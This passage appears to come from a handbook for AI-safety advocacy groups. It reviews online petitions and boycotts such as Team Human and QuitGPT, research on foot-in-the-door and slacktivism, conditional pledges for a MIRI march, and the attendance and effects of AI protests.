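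This wasn't an experiment, so something else may have moved the public first and the politicians a little later. Politicians also risk much less by tweeting about a subject than by voting on it. Still, the finding about supporters is useful to a campaign with a short list of targets. If a Republican state senator is undecided about the audit bill, twenty posts from her own supporters may influence her more than a thousand from people who would never vote for her.

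### Team Human and its signatures

In the Team Human campaign, which launched on 3 October 2026, online creators ask their followers to sign a two-sentence statement that calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". More than 60 creators lead the campaign, including the engineer Mark Rober and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The Center for AI Safety supports the campaign and promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

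The campaign advertises its creators' combined 300 million subscribers. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure doesn't count people or signatures. Someone who subscribes to both Rober and Kurzgesagt is counted twice. Rober's channel alone accounts for 83 million, more than a quarter of the total. Some of the other large channels make videos for children, who can't vote.

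Team Human's campaign site, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, gave no signature count the day after the launch, and neither did the Center for AI Safety's press release four days later. Both were early, but the campaign would probably have mentioned it if it had collected a million signatures in its first week.

Other AI petitions give some idea of how many signatures to expect. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence collected almost 65,000 in October 2025, the month it was released. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which asks Congress for binding safety laws, had 29,455 by late October 2026. If Team Human matched the larger figure, it would have about one signature for every 4,600 subscriptions. That would be a good result for a petition, but it would mean that the 300 million subscriptions are a poor guide to the campaign's political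 strength.

Team Human made one very sensible choice in asking signers for their postcode, which lets it send each signature to the right representative. If 65,000 Americans signed and they were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each office would get about 150 names. A list of 150 constituents gives an office more to act on than a global total, which mostly impresses journalists.

It is less clear what the office should do. The site proposes tracking AI chips and creating an international watchdog, but the statement that people sign doesn't name a government, bill or date. The creators also signed for different reasons. Lindsay Nikole, who makes videos about animals, says she signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight AI misinformation. A lawmaker could try to satisfy either of them without slowing AI development.

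### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT was the largest attempt in early 2026 to threaten an AI company's sales. At the end of February, Anthropic refused an arrangement with the US Department of Defense, and OpenAI announced that it would deploy its models on the department's classified network. QuitGPT asked people everywhere to stop using ChatGPT. NDTV quoted its website as saying that the campaign wanted to "make an example of ChatGPT" and send a signal to "ICE enablers", companies it accused of helping the US immigration enforcement agency. The campaign was mainly a protest about state power and had little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

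On 2 March, Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported QuitGPT's claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Within days the claimed figure rose to 2.5 million. But Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott. NDTV adds that QuitGPT estimated the total from website signatures, share counts and data on app use, so it may include the same person several times. Even if 2.5 million different people had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

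Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports independent figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. New downloads fell by 13% that day and another 5% the next. This is much better evidence than the QuitGPT campaign's own count, but it doesn't show how many people left, how many of them had paid for ChatGPT, or how many came back.

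OpenAI quickly gave way on part of the contract. On 2 March Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would add protections against surveillance, according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*. He also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not get access unless the contract changed again. Few monthly subscriptions could have run out by then, so OpenAI was probably responding more to embarrassment, or fear of what might follow, than to lost income. Bad press would have put pressure on the company even without a boycott, so QuitGPT deserves only part of the credit.

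The concession also didn't match the request. QuitGPT had asked people to leave and hoped to "push OpenAI over the edge", which OpenAI could not agree to. If the boycott had asked for the contract to ban domestic surveillance, it could have announced a partial victory on 2 March and told its supporters what was still missing.

An AI safety group has a further reason to be careful about copying QuitGPT. Many people who left ChatGPT apparently went to a competitor. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and by 51% the next day. A boycott of one company can reward a rival for behaving better, which is useful if the issue is a military contract. But such a boycott does little to slow a race between AI companies, because the money moves to another company in the race.

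### How social media campaigns fail

The most common failure is a video that many people watch but few act on. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes a TikTok video about sexualised deepfakes that got more than 2.2 million likes, and a clip of a robot shooting a man with a toy gun in a role play, which got more than 300,000 views. According to the article, such videos aim for intensity rather than action. Some commenters sounded hopeless. Likes are token support, which takes almost no effort and may or may not lead to further action. A group can spot this failure by comparing views with clicks on the link. If a popular video produced hardly any clicks, the next one should make one specific request before most viewers leave.

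Pressure on a company can also turn into harassment of its employees. This is wrong and, after the petrol bomb at Altman's home, clearly dangerous. It also drives away allies among the employees of AI companies, more than 1,200 of whom signed the July letter. A group should criticise decisions and the executives who made them, and leave junior staff, families and home addresses alone. If replies to its posts start naming an engineer, it should delete them where it can and publicly tell its followers to stop.

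A creator's reputation can hurt the campaign. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that Hank Green, who co-founded SciShow, faced a backlash in August 2026 over his own use of AI, which led other creators to reconsider theirs. Before paying a creator to warn about AI, a group should ask how she uses it and whether she would be happy to tell her audience.

Paying creators does little harm if viewers know about it. Team Human says that its creators received nothing for joining, but that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which creators must label, according to Diario TI. Both statements can be true, but a hostile reporter may conflate them, so a creator who has taken the Center's money should also disclose it in any video about Team Human.

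The AI industry can pay creators too, and it has far more money than safety groups do. A label on a sponsored video may not tell viewers where the money came from. Build American AI, Leading the Future's advertising offshoot, can keep its donors secret, so if it sponsored a creator, an honest label could name the group without revealing who funds it. Safety groups should publish their own donors and payments before they complain about this.

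80,000 Hours claims that bot farms, which run large numbers of automated accounts, are posting against AI regulation on X to make that view look popular. Its evidence is that the writer sees such posts every day when he tweets, though he says nobody knows for sure who is behind them. This doesn't establish the claim, because real people also post short, repetitive, angry replies, and someone who tweets often about AI regulation will attract them. Better evidence would be a list of accounts that appeared in the same week, posted the same text at the same times, or turned out to share an owner.

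The worry is still reasonable, because fake support can work. The ten likes and shares that swayed Chinese regulators came from accounts run by a promotion company, and the regulators apparently couldn't tell. AI safety groups shouldn't buy the same service, even though it costs only a few dollars, for the same reason that they shouldn't ghostwrite op-eds. If a single purchase were exposed, a lawmaker's office could dismiss the genuine posts too. 80,000 Hours instead recommends that ordinary people post their own views, which is slower but honest.

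### Running a pressure campaign

Campaigns can find good demands in companies' own promises. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, which included a promise to have an outside party assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so no regulator will fine a company that does this badly or late. The librarian's group could press the companies to keep this promise while the audit bill waits for its committee vote on 12 March.

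1. *Name one company.* OpenAI and Anthropic had already said that they would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so one of the other four is a better target. If rivals have accepted something similar, it is hard for the company to call the request impossible.

2. *Demand something it can do by a date.* "Name your outside assessor and publish a summary of its findings by 5 March" is enough. The company can do it without stopping any work, and the senator will have a week to read the result, or to ask why there isn't one.

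3. *Ask privately first.* Write to the company's policy team and allow two weeks. Private complaints had some effect even in China, and if the company ignores the letter, the group can truthfully say so in public.

4. *Decide what would count as a win.* The group might accept the assessor's name now and the findings in April, but not a blog post about how seriously the company takes safety. If members argue about this after the company has replied, it will look as though nothing could satisfy them.

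5. *Recruit people by private message.* Ask each supporter for one post, in her own words and from her own account, in the same week. Give her the text of the promise and a link to it. Don't supply a finished post, because fifty identical ones look automated.

6. *Tag somebody who has power over the company.* That could be the senator, the chair of her committee, or the attorney general if the company may have broken a state law. A post that tags only the company reaches its communications staff, who have little reason to reply.

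7. *Ring the office as well.* A staffer may never see the posts. Two or three constituents can tell him that the company hasn't kept its promise and ask whether the senator has noticed.

8. *Write down the right numbers.* Record how many different people posted, how many of them live in the district, whether the company replied, and whether the senator asked it anything. Do this on the day before the campaign too, or there will be nothing to compare with.

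9. *Stop when the company complies.* Thank it in public and tell everyone who posted. Companies talk to each other, and the next one is more likely to agree if it has seen that the complaints end.

10. *Change something if nobody answers in a month.* If hundreds of people posted and the company stayed silent, more posts probably won't help, and the group should spend its time on the senator. If only nine people posted, it hasn't tested the tactic yet and should find out why the others didn't.

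## Leading supporters from small actions to larger ones

Someone who signs a petition about AI shows the campaign that she agrees with it and usually gives her contact details. Many organisers then follow a ladder of actions, a planned sequence of requests that starts with something quick and becomes more demanding. They might ask her to write to her senator the next month, then to come to a meeting, and eventually to run a petition stall herself.

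Psychologists make two opposite predictions about what a supporter will do after a small first step, and experiments have found both results. She may become more committed because she begins to see herself as a person who does something about AI. Or she may feel she has done her part and delete the next email.

### The foot-in-the-door experiments

The belief that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one goes back to two experiments in California, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966 as *Compliance Without Pressure*. In the first, a caller asked housewives a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he rang again and asked if five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the contents. Of the women who had answered his questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had not had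 the first call.

The caller asked women in another group if they would answer the questions, but didn't ask the questions even when they agreed. About 33% of them later let the men in. Doing the small task therefore seems to have mattered more than agreeing to it, although each group had only 36 women.

In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked people either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Fewer than 17% of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign. In the other three groups, about 48% agreed, even when the first request had been to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful.

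People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on a blog for psychology teachers, notes that in their California study Freedman and Fraser counted everyone who received the small request, including those who refused it. This makes the result more convincing, because counting only those who agreed would have meant comparing unusually cooperative people with everyone else. Campaigns make this mistake when they credit a petition because its signers volunteer more than strangers do.

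Later research found a much smaller effect. Beaman and colleagues pooled the experiments in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and concluded that the effect was real but weak, and that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, they report that the small request worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and made no significant difference in either country in 2013. They add that nobody has obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

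Textbooks make stronger claims for the technique. *14.3 Effects of Others' Requests*, from a psychology textbook, describes it as especially effective for political causes and charities. A small field study of bar customers by Taylor and Booth-Butterfield (1993) offers some support. People who had signed a petition against drunk driving were more likely to let someone call them a taxi when they later had too much to drink. But taking a taxi also benefits the person who takes it, unlike spending an evening phoning voters.

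Nobody is sure why the effect occurs when it does. The usual explanation is that people infer what they are like from what they have just done, but Dolinski (2009) reports results that seriously challenge it. The textbook suggests that people may instead feel committed to the person who asked them. That can't explain the signs in California, since a different person made the second request. It could still matter in a local group, where the librarian who collected a signature can also phone the signer with the next request.

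### When a small step replaces a larger one

Freedman and Fraser's first requests took a little effort. Online campaigns often ask for less, such as a like or a badge on a profile picture. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kristofferson, White and Peloza tested what people do after giving this token support.

In one experiment, at a Canadian university in the days before Remembrance Day, a researcher offered some passers-by a free poppy to wear, offered others one in an envelope, and offered a third group nothing. Further along the corridor, somebody asked all of them to donate to veterans. Those with a poppy in an envelope gave the most, while those who wore theirs gave about as little as people who had not been offered one. Later experiments with other tokens of support, including petitions, had a similar result. People who had first shown their support privately went on to help more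 than those who had shown it publicly.

Kristofferson and colleagues explain that people want both to look good to others and to act on their own values. Wearing a poppy satisfies the first desire, so the request for money motivates them less. Someone who keeps the poppy in her pocket hasn't made an impression on others, so she can explain taking it only by telling herself that she cares about veterans. The difference between public and private supporters disappears when people already feel that the cause fits their values. *Slackers unite* (2013), a summary of the research, therefore advises charities to make token support more private or to highlight the values that supporters share with the cause.

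Wearing a poppy did no harm compared with getting no poppy, so the poppy results don't show that clicking makes people lazy, though critics of online activism sometimes cite this work as proof. An experiment by Cornelissen comes closer to showing it. People who could tick a box saying "I support UNICEF" afterwards thought of fewer slogans for the charity than people who had no box to tick, but they were just as likely to buy a chocolate bar that UNICEF was selling. In *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (2013), Lee and Hsieh found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a charity working on the same issue, though some of those signers would probably have donated anyway.

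The results conflict less than they seem to. People are more likely to agree to a larger request when the first step took some effort, which would explain why answering the soap questions led more people to agree than only promising to answer them. They are also more likely to agree when the next request continues the same work, as the lawn sign did for people who already had a small sign about driving. People are most likely to stop after the first step when it takes no effort, everyone can see it, and they have no strong feelings about the cause.

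But privacy can't be the whole explanation. Neighbours could see the small driving sign, and it still led to the highest rate of agreement in either of the 1966 experiments. Perhaps it mattered that people had to keep the sign up for two weeks, whereas a like takes only a second.

Many petition sites show new signers a thank-you page with a request to share the petition with friends. If Kristofferson and colleagues are right, this is a poor second step, because it turns a private act into a public display with no further request. The page could give signers their senator's phone number instead. The campaign would lose some sharing, which may be how it finds new signers, so a group that mainly wants a longer list might reasonably keep the share button.

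### MicroCommit and PauseAI's action lists

MicroCommit is a website that gives supporters a few small tasks a week on AI risk. Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, built the site. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* promotes it to people who can spare just five minutes a week. By the end of May 2026, MicroCommit had more than 1,500 users, who had reviewed 8,500 requests, according to Torchbearer Community's *Our impact*.

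That is fewer than six requests per user in total. Someone who did one task a week would reach six in six weeks, so most users either joined recently or use the site much less than intended. Torchbearer Community also mentions 140,000 messages to lawmakers, but that is a joint count with ControlAI, whose own contact tools probably account for most of them.

ControlAI's figures suggest that participation falls steeply as requests grow. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, according to lgonza. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) states that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had contacted a lawmaker through ControlAI's tools by January 2026. If all of them were on the list, about 15% of subscribers had written at least once, which is a high rate for any campaign. MicroCommit's 1,500 users equal less than 1%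 of the list. These percentages are rough because the numbers come from different months and some people will have found the tools without joining the list.

MicroCommit makes tasks easy to start, but it is less clear that it leads supporters to larger actions. A supporter who gets only five-minute tasks can do them for a year without hearing that her town has a local group. Occasional invitations to longer tasks would fix this, and they should go first to people who have done every task for a month.

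PauseAI's long-standing *Take action* page lists actions in no order of difficulty. It starts with joining, followed by emailing a politician, protesting, lobbying, handing out flyers and signing petitions. Newcomers have plenty to choose from, but they have to work out for themselves what a sensible second step would be.

A preview of PauseAI's redesigned *Get Involved* page sorts actions by how much time people have. Someone with five minutes can sign petitions or use MicroCommit, someone with an hour can write to their representative, and someone with a free day can attend an event. People who want to go "all in" can apply for a small grant or start a chapter. This is better because a keen newcomer can start with one of the larger actions. But the page lists calling legislators' offices under "a few hours", even though a call takes a few minutes and may be the most useful action on the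 page in the week before a vote.

### MIRI's march that needs 100,000 people

MIRI instead uses a conditional pledge to get people to promise something large. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for its leaders' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets visitors pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. MIRI would then schedule the march and try to give at least a month's notice.

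This is a conditional pledge, or what economists call an assurance contract. Suppose a woman in Ohio would travel to Washington to join 100,000 people but not to join 500, and thousands of others feel the same. If none of them knows what the rest will do, they all stay home, even though they would all have gone if they had known the others were willing. The pledge lets each of them promise to go without risking ending up in a small crowd, and the counter shows how many others have promised.

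Raemon, who designed the pledge page, explains in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that such a pledge takes little effort to offer. MIRI had not yet decided to push hard for the march, and the page was there for people who would obviously go. At the time, 711 people had signed, and Raemon hoped to pass 1,000, which he thought was the lowest number that would make the march look possible and so attract more pledges.

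By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the pledges MIRI needed, and 1,896 had signed up only for news. This was before the alarming events of that summer and autumn. MIRI's site lists the pledge as the second thing a supporter can do, after contacting their representatives. Scott Alexander recommended it in September on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten, though he admitted he was still looking for a good answer to what ordinary readers should do.

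Actual protests have been far smaller than MIRI's threshold. The organiser of a San Francisco march in March 2026 called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, with nearly 200 people. About 400 came to the next one in July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). MIRI is asking for 250 times that many. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that hundreds marched in London in November.

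The first weakness of a conditional pledge is that it means least when the target is far away. Someone who signs when the count is 1,056 has little reason to expect to travel, so her promise is close to token support. If the count reached 99,000, signing would mean a trip the next month, and early signers might back out. If 60% of 100,000 pledgers turned up, MIRI would have 60,000 marchers. At that rate, it would need about 167,000 pledges to get 100,000 marchers, unless news of the march brought in people who had never pledged.

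The lack of a date makes this worse. One commenter on Raemon's post said that even with 30 days' notice, he could attend on fewer than half of all days. Raemon expects most people to mean only that they will make an honest effort to come, and considered adding a button for people who were 80% sure.

A single threshold also wastes any success short of it. With 60,000 pledges, MIRI could hold by far the largest protest about AI yet, but under its own rule it would not march. Several commenters proposed starting with 10,000 people or setting a separate target for each city. One pointed to Moscow in 2011, where a first rally of at least 50,000 people showed others that it was safe to come, and a larger one followed. Raemon replied that a march of 10,000 would take almost as much work as one of 100,000, and that MIRI would have to ask famous supporters for the same favours twice. He also thinks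 that people are more willing to make one big effort than several.

His argument about favours is good if the crowd would come because of the celebrities. But it depends on getting 100,000 people at the first attempt, and nobody in the field has brought together even 1,000. A march of 10,000 would at least show how many of the people who pledge to come turn up.

The wording may put some people off too. According to the page, everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. One commenter put the probability of that outcome below 50% and objected to statements that seemed to speak for everyone at the march, but still said there was a decent chance of joining. Raemon guesses that a protest this large would need a broader message.

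Conditional pledges may suit companies better than crowds. Stop the AI Race wants each company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. That takes a handful of signatures rather than 100,000, and each signer would be watching the others closely. The hard part is verifying a pause, because a company can count marchers but can't see what a rival is training.

### How many people are left at each step

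Greenpeace UK's Climate Vote campaign asked people to promise to vote with the climate in mind. It is a useful example because Greenpeace had resources that no AI safety group has. According to lgonza, the campaign collected 223,737 pledges and trained 2,500 volunteers in about a year. The volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and made 14,000 phone calls, and supporters sent 10,315 emails to candidates.

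Fewer than 5% of the people who pledged wrote to a candidate, even if each email came from a different person. The number of trained volunteers was about 1% of the number of pledges. The share of pledgers who went on to volunteer was probably smaller, because many volunteers must have joined first and then collected pledges. They can't have collected most of the pledges on doorsteps, though, since that would mean more than four pledges per door.

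This may not matter to Greenpeace, because it wanted votes, and a supporter who voted as she had promised did what the campaign asked even if she never wrote an email. But an AI safety group that collects signatures to find people who will lobby a senator needs some signers to take that larger step.

In an invented example, a campaign leads 10,000 petition signers through three more steps, each with its own conversion rate, so the losses multiply.

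| Step | Conversion rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the petition | – | 10,000 |
| Write personally to a lawmaker | 8% | 800 |
| Attend a meeting | 10% | 80 |
| Take on a lasting role | 15% | 12 |

None of these rates is bad, but together they leave 12 people, or 0.12% of the signers. If the campaign had directly asked all 10,000 signers to take on a lasting role and 0.3% had agreed, it would have had 30.

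Whether it is worth leading supporters through small steps first depends on the campaign's goal. The steps produced 800 personal letters and 12 recruits, and the recruits were a bonus if the campaign wanted the letters. If it only wanted recruits, it should have asked signers to join directly, as long as more than 0.12% of them (one in 833) would have agreed.

The 12 might be better recruits than the 30, because they have already written a letter and sat through a meeting, and the organisers have met them. But they would have to be much better to make up for their smaller number. If 90% of the 12 were still active after six months, that would be about 11 people. The 30 would match that if only 36% of them stayed.

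The rates in the table rise from 8% to 10% to 15%, but this doesn't show that the steps make people more committed. The rates would also rise if each step only filtered out the less committed people. The campaign can test this by splitting its signers at random, leading 5,000 through the steps and asking the other 5,000 to take the lasting role immediately. At the rates above, it would get 6 recruits from the first group and 15 from the second, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance. It would need to repeat the test on the next batch of signers before reorganising around the result.

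Leading supporters gradually from small actions to larger ones makes most sense when a long-term role requires skills that people can only learn by doing smaller tasks first, such as briefing a lawmaker, or when the group has to trust someone before giving them responsibility. It makes least sense just before a vote. A group with three weeks left needs phone calls, so it should ask every petition signer in the district to make one.

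### Asking for the large thing first

A campaign can also reverse the order by making a large request first and a smaller one after it is refused. In the 1970s, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked American students to work with young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Almost everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for one afternoon, and half agreed. Of the students asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed.

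German researchers recently put the same questions to 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for SPSP, an association of social psychologists. By late 2026, this result made starting with the larger request look like the more dependable of the two techniques, at least face to face. Cialdini's explanation is that the smaller request then seems like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. People have less reason to see it as a concession when it comes by email.

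For the campaign with 10,000 signers, this suggests asking everyone to take the lasting role, then asking those who decline to write a letter. If 30 accepted and the rest went up the ladder at the rates in the table, the total would be 42. The actual total would be somewhat lower, because some of the 30 would probably have reached the top of the ladder anyway, but it would be at least 30. The campaign would also keep nearly all of its letters. The main drawback is that some signers will be annoyed and leave the list, so the group should count how many do.

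Humans in Control recruits in roughly this way. Its August 2026 call for volunteers asked for people who could give regular time and lead a team or project, and also offered a single day of action in November for those who wanted something smaller.

### Building a short ladder

Suppose the librarian's group collects 300 signatures for the audit bill in January, at the library and a farmers' market. All the signers live in the senator's district, and her committee votes on 12 March. The group wants calls to her office before the vote and a few new members who will stay after it.

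Volunteers should contact signers within the week, while they still remember the conversation at the market stall. The evidence for hurrying is indirect. Half of an op-ed's effect on opinion fades within ten days, and the effect of a conversation presumably fades too, but Freedman and Fraser's effect survived a two-week gap between requests. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger found in *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999) that making a larger request immediately after a small one can leave people less willing to agree than if they had never received the small request. The volunteer should therefore take the signature, say that somebody will be in touch, and leave the larger request for later.

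*A follow-up request may work better if it continues the last one.* People in California who had displayed a small sign about driving were much more willing to display a large one. A signer who has asked a senator to support audits could next be asked to phone the senator's office with the same message. Joining a protest about data centres or donating to the national organisation would involve a new subject and a new kind of task. The evidence that similarity helps comes from groups of about two dozen people in 1966, so it is only a reason to choose between requests that are otherwise equally useful.

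*Having a person ask* is the best supported of these rules. In Han's experiments with a health reform group, requests that referred to what a member had said or done got two to three times as many people to act, or more. Private messages on Twitter worked when public ones didn't. If the volunteer at the stall notes that a signer is a hospital receptionist who worries about patient records, the caller can begin with that. At ten minutes each, 300 calls take 50 hours, or about eight hours for each of six members.

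The group should keep the small step modest, without handing out badges at the stall or telling signers that they have made a huge difference. It can thank them and mention that the senator's office has had hardly any calls. It should also tell signers why the bill matters to people like them, if Kristofferson and colleagues are right that supporters who feel a cause fits their values keep helping even after a public gesture.

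*Keen people can skip steps.* Some signers will ask at the stall how they can help. The librarian should invite them to the next meeting right away and give them a job there, because nothing in the research suggests that willing people benefit from doing something easier first. She might also first ask each of them for more than she expects, such as running the stall every Saturday until the vote, and then settle for one Saturday.

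If 8% of the 300 signers call the office, the senator will hear from 24 constituents, slightly more than the 22 who were enough to sway some legislators in Michigan. Those calls would be worth the 50 hours even if nobody joined.

The group could also use a conditional pledge, kept small enough to work. Each supporter promises to attend the hearing on 12 March if at least 25 of them do. The date and place are fixed, a group with a dozen active members can reach the target, and supporters know some of the others who have signed. The librarian sets a deadline of 1 March. If only 18 have signed by then, she tells them so and asks each of them to ring the office instead, so that they can still help.

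A ladder usually fails because nobody moves past the first step. A campaign may not notice, because it reports the size of its list and the list keeps growing. The librarian can spot this early if she records every two weeks how many people signed, called, came to a meeting and took on a job. If signatures double but calls stay the same, collecting more names won't help, and she should move volunteers from the stall to the phones. If people call but never come to a meeting, she could ask a few of them why, since they may work on the evening she chose.

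## Deciding whether to escalate to protest and disruption

Writing to a senator takes a supporter a few minutes, while a protest can take up a Saturday and some kinds can leave her with a criminal record. Groups tend to consider escalating when letters and meetings stop producing results, or when news such as the Hugging Face break-in makes patient work feel too slow.

### Five kinds of protest

Campaigners against AI companies have used five main kinds of protest, here roughly in order of cost and risk.

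1. *A permitted rally.* The group agrees a time and place with the authorities, and almost every campaign accepts this. PauseAI asks its protesters to follow a code of conduct, which requires them to obey the law, report threatening behaviour and talk about solutions instead of doom.

2. *A march.* This takes more planning and more people, since 40 marchers on a wide street look like a failure. PauseAI, Pull the Plug and Stop the AI Race have all held marches.

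3. *A hunger strike.* It is usually legal but can permanently damage the striker's health. So far a few individuals have chosen it, and no large group has made it a regular tactic.

4. *A disrupted event.* Protesters interrupt a conference or walk into a lobby, and security staff throw them out. Pull the Plug favours this. One of its members gave a speech from a chair at a London AI conference, and the clip got 153,000 likes on Instagram, according to Formosa Deportiva. A milder version took place near Seattle in August 2026, when protesters in pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into an OpenAI lobby and wished the company a happy "Rogue Day", as Bishop (2026), in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, reported.

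5. *A sit-in.* Protesters refuse to leave, so they should expect arrest. Stop AI, a small group in San Francisco, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI and PauseAI US both reject law-breaking.

Stop AI exists because of that disagreement. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she had expelled Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, calls tactics such as blocking roads "extremely counterproductive" because AI companies could then dismiss the whole movement as criminal.

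Protesters can face legal penalties long after a protest. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, helped block OpenAI's entrance in February 2025. A jury convicted her in June 2026, and she began a seven-day jail sentence that August, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*. The jury rejected her defence that the danger from AI made the blockade necessary, even though Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, testified for her.

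### Attendance and results

Protests about AI have grown quickly but remain small. The table gives the main ones up to early December 2026.

| Date | Protest | People | Demand or slogan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind | a few | End the race to superintelligence | Neither company paused |
| February 2026 | March in London | about 300 at its peak | Company heads should publicly support a pause | No pause |
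| March 2026 | March in San Francisco | nearly 200 | Companies should commit to a pause | No commitment |
| August 2026 | Sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office | more than 30 | "Stop Stealing Our Future" | 13 arrests |
| October 2026 | "Freeze AI Now" rallies at 50 US sites | about two dozen in San Francisco | Freeze AI until Congress sets rules | No freeze |
| 21 November 2026 | March in London | hundreds, perhaps 1,000 | Pause advanced AI | No pause |
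| 5 December 2026 | March in London | hundreds | "People-led" regulation | Too early to tell |

Reichstadter went without food outside Anthropic for 30 days, according to Futurism. *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* (Waite, 2025) covers a hunger strike by other activists outside DeepMind's London offices. A hunger strike puts most pressure on an opponent who would be blamed for a death and could easily prevent it. Neither company could stop its main work without handing the lead to rivals, so the strikers were very unlikely to get what they asked for.

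Students from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, joined QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America in a sit-in in the lobby of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office. *Stop Stealing Our Future* (Common Dreams, 2026) and *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) report that police arrested 13 of them after two hours. The students' complaints included jobs, drinking water and political donations, so even a sympathetic OpenAI lobbyist could not have ended the protest by agreeing to a specific demand.

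Organisers' claims about scale need checking. The October rallies took place in 50 cities and campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters. For the London march in February, Pull the Plug claimed 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, while Transformer reported about 300 at the peak. The November figure is the least certain, since Yeni Şafak reported hundreds and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000. If the higher number is right, the November protest was the largest focused on advanced AI so far.

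PauseAI organised the November march around one demand. More than 30 organisations supported Pull the Plug's march two weeks later, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). That march included groups opposed to local data centres, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Both marches drew hundreds of people. The counts are too rough to show which was larger, but Pull the Plug's wider coalition and vaguer demand did not produce an obviously bigger crowd.

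*One year of PauseAI UK*, the British group's report on its own work, estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. The group hopes that a march of a million people could one day push the prime minister to open negotiations on a pause. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February 2026 to a million at the end of 2032, but many of the group's members expect superintelligence sooner. The group is counting on a serious AI accident to speed up the growth.

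The prime minister called for an international agreement on AI ten days after the November march, but the march may not have prompted it. The government's own experts had already briefed him, and ETV Bharat reports that an AI-enabled cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions.

### What protests do to votes and opinion

The effects of protests are hard to measure because protests happen where people already support the cause. Rain keeps protesters at home, so some economists compare places where it unexpectedly rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. *Do protests work?*, a review whose author discloses a donation to PauseAI US, examines five studies of this general kind and concludes that protests very probably work in some circumstances.

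The best evidence comes from the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country in April 2009. Republicans' vote share at a later election was about one percentage point lower in places where it rained on the rallies. Rain on that day predicted votes better than rain on nearly all of 627 other dates, so the result is unlikely to come from rainy places simply voting differently. A study of Earth Day in 1970 found that people in places where it had rained that day supported environmental spending less years later.

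The Tea Party study implies about 13 extra Republican votes per protester, while a study of the 2017 Women's March implies about three extra votes per protester for female candidates. Both groups of protesters had candidates to vote for, but a voter impressed by an AI march may find nobody on the ballot who wants a pause.

Recent protests look less effective. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, about issues including guns, immigration and the environment. The protests generated a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinion, voting and policy. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, which increased support for the Democrats and led to more legislative activity on race. Gethin and Pons suggest that confrontational protest works better than orderly demonstrations.

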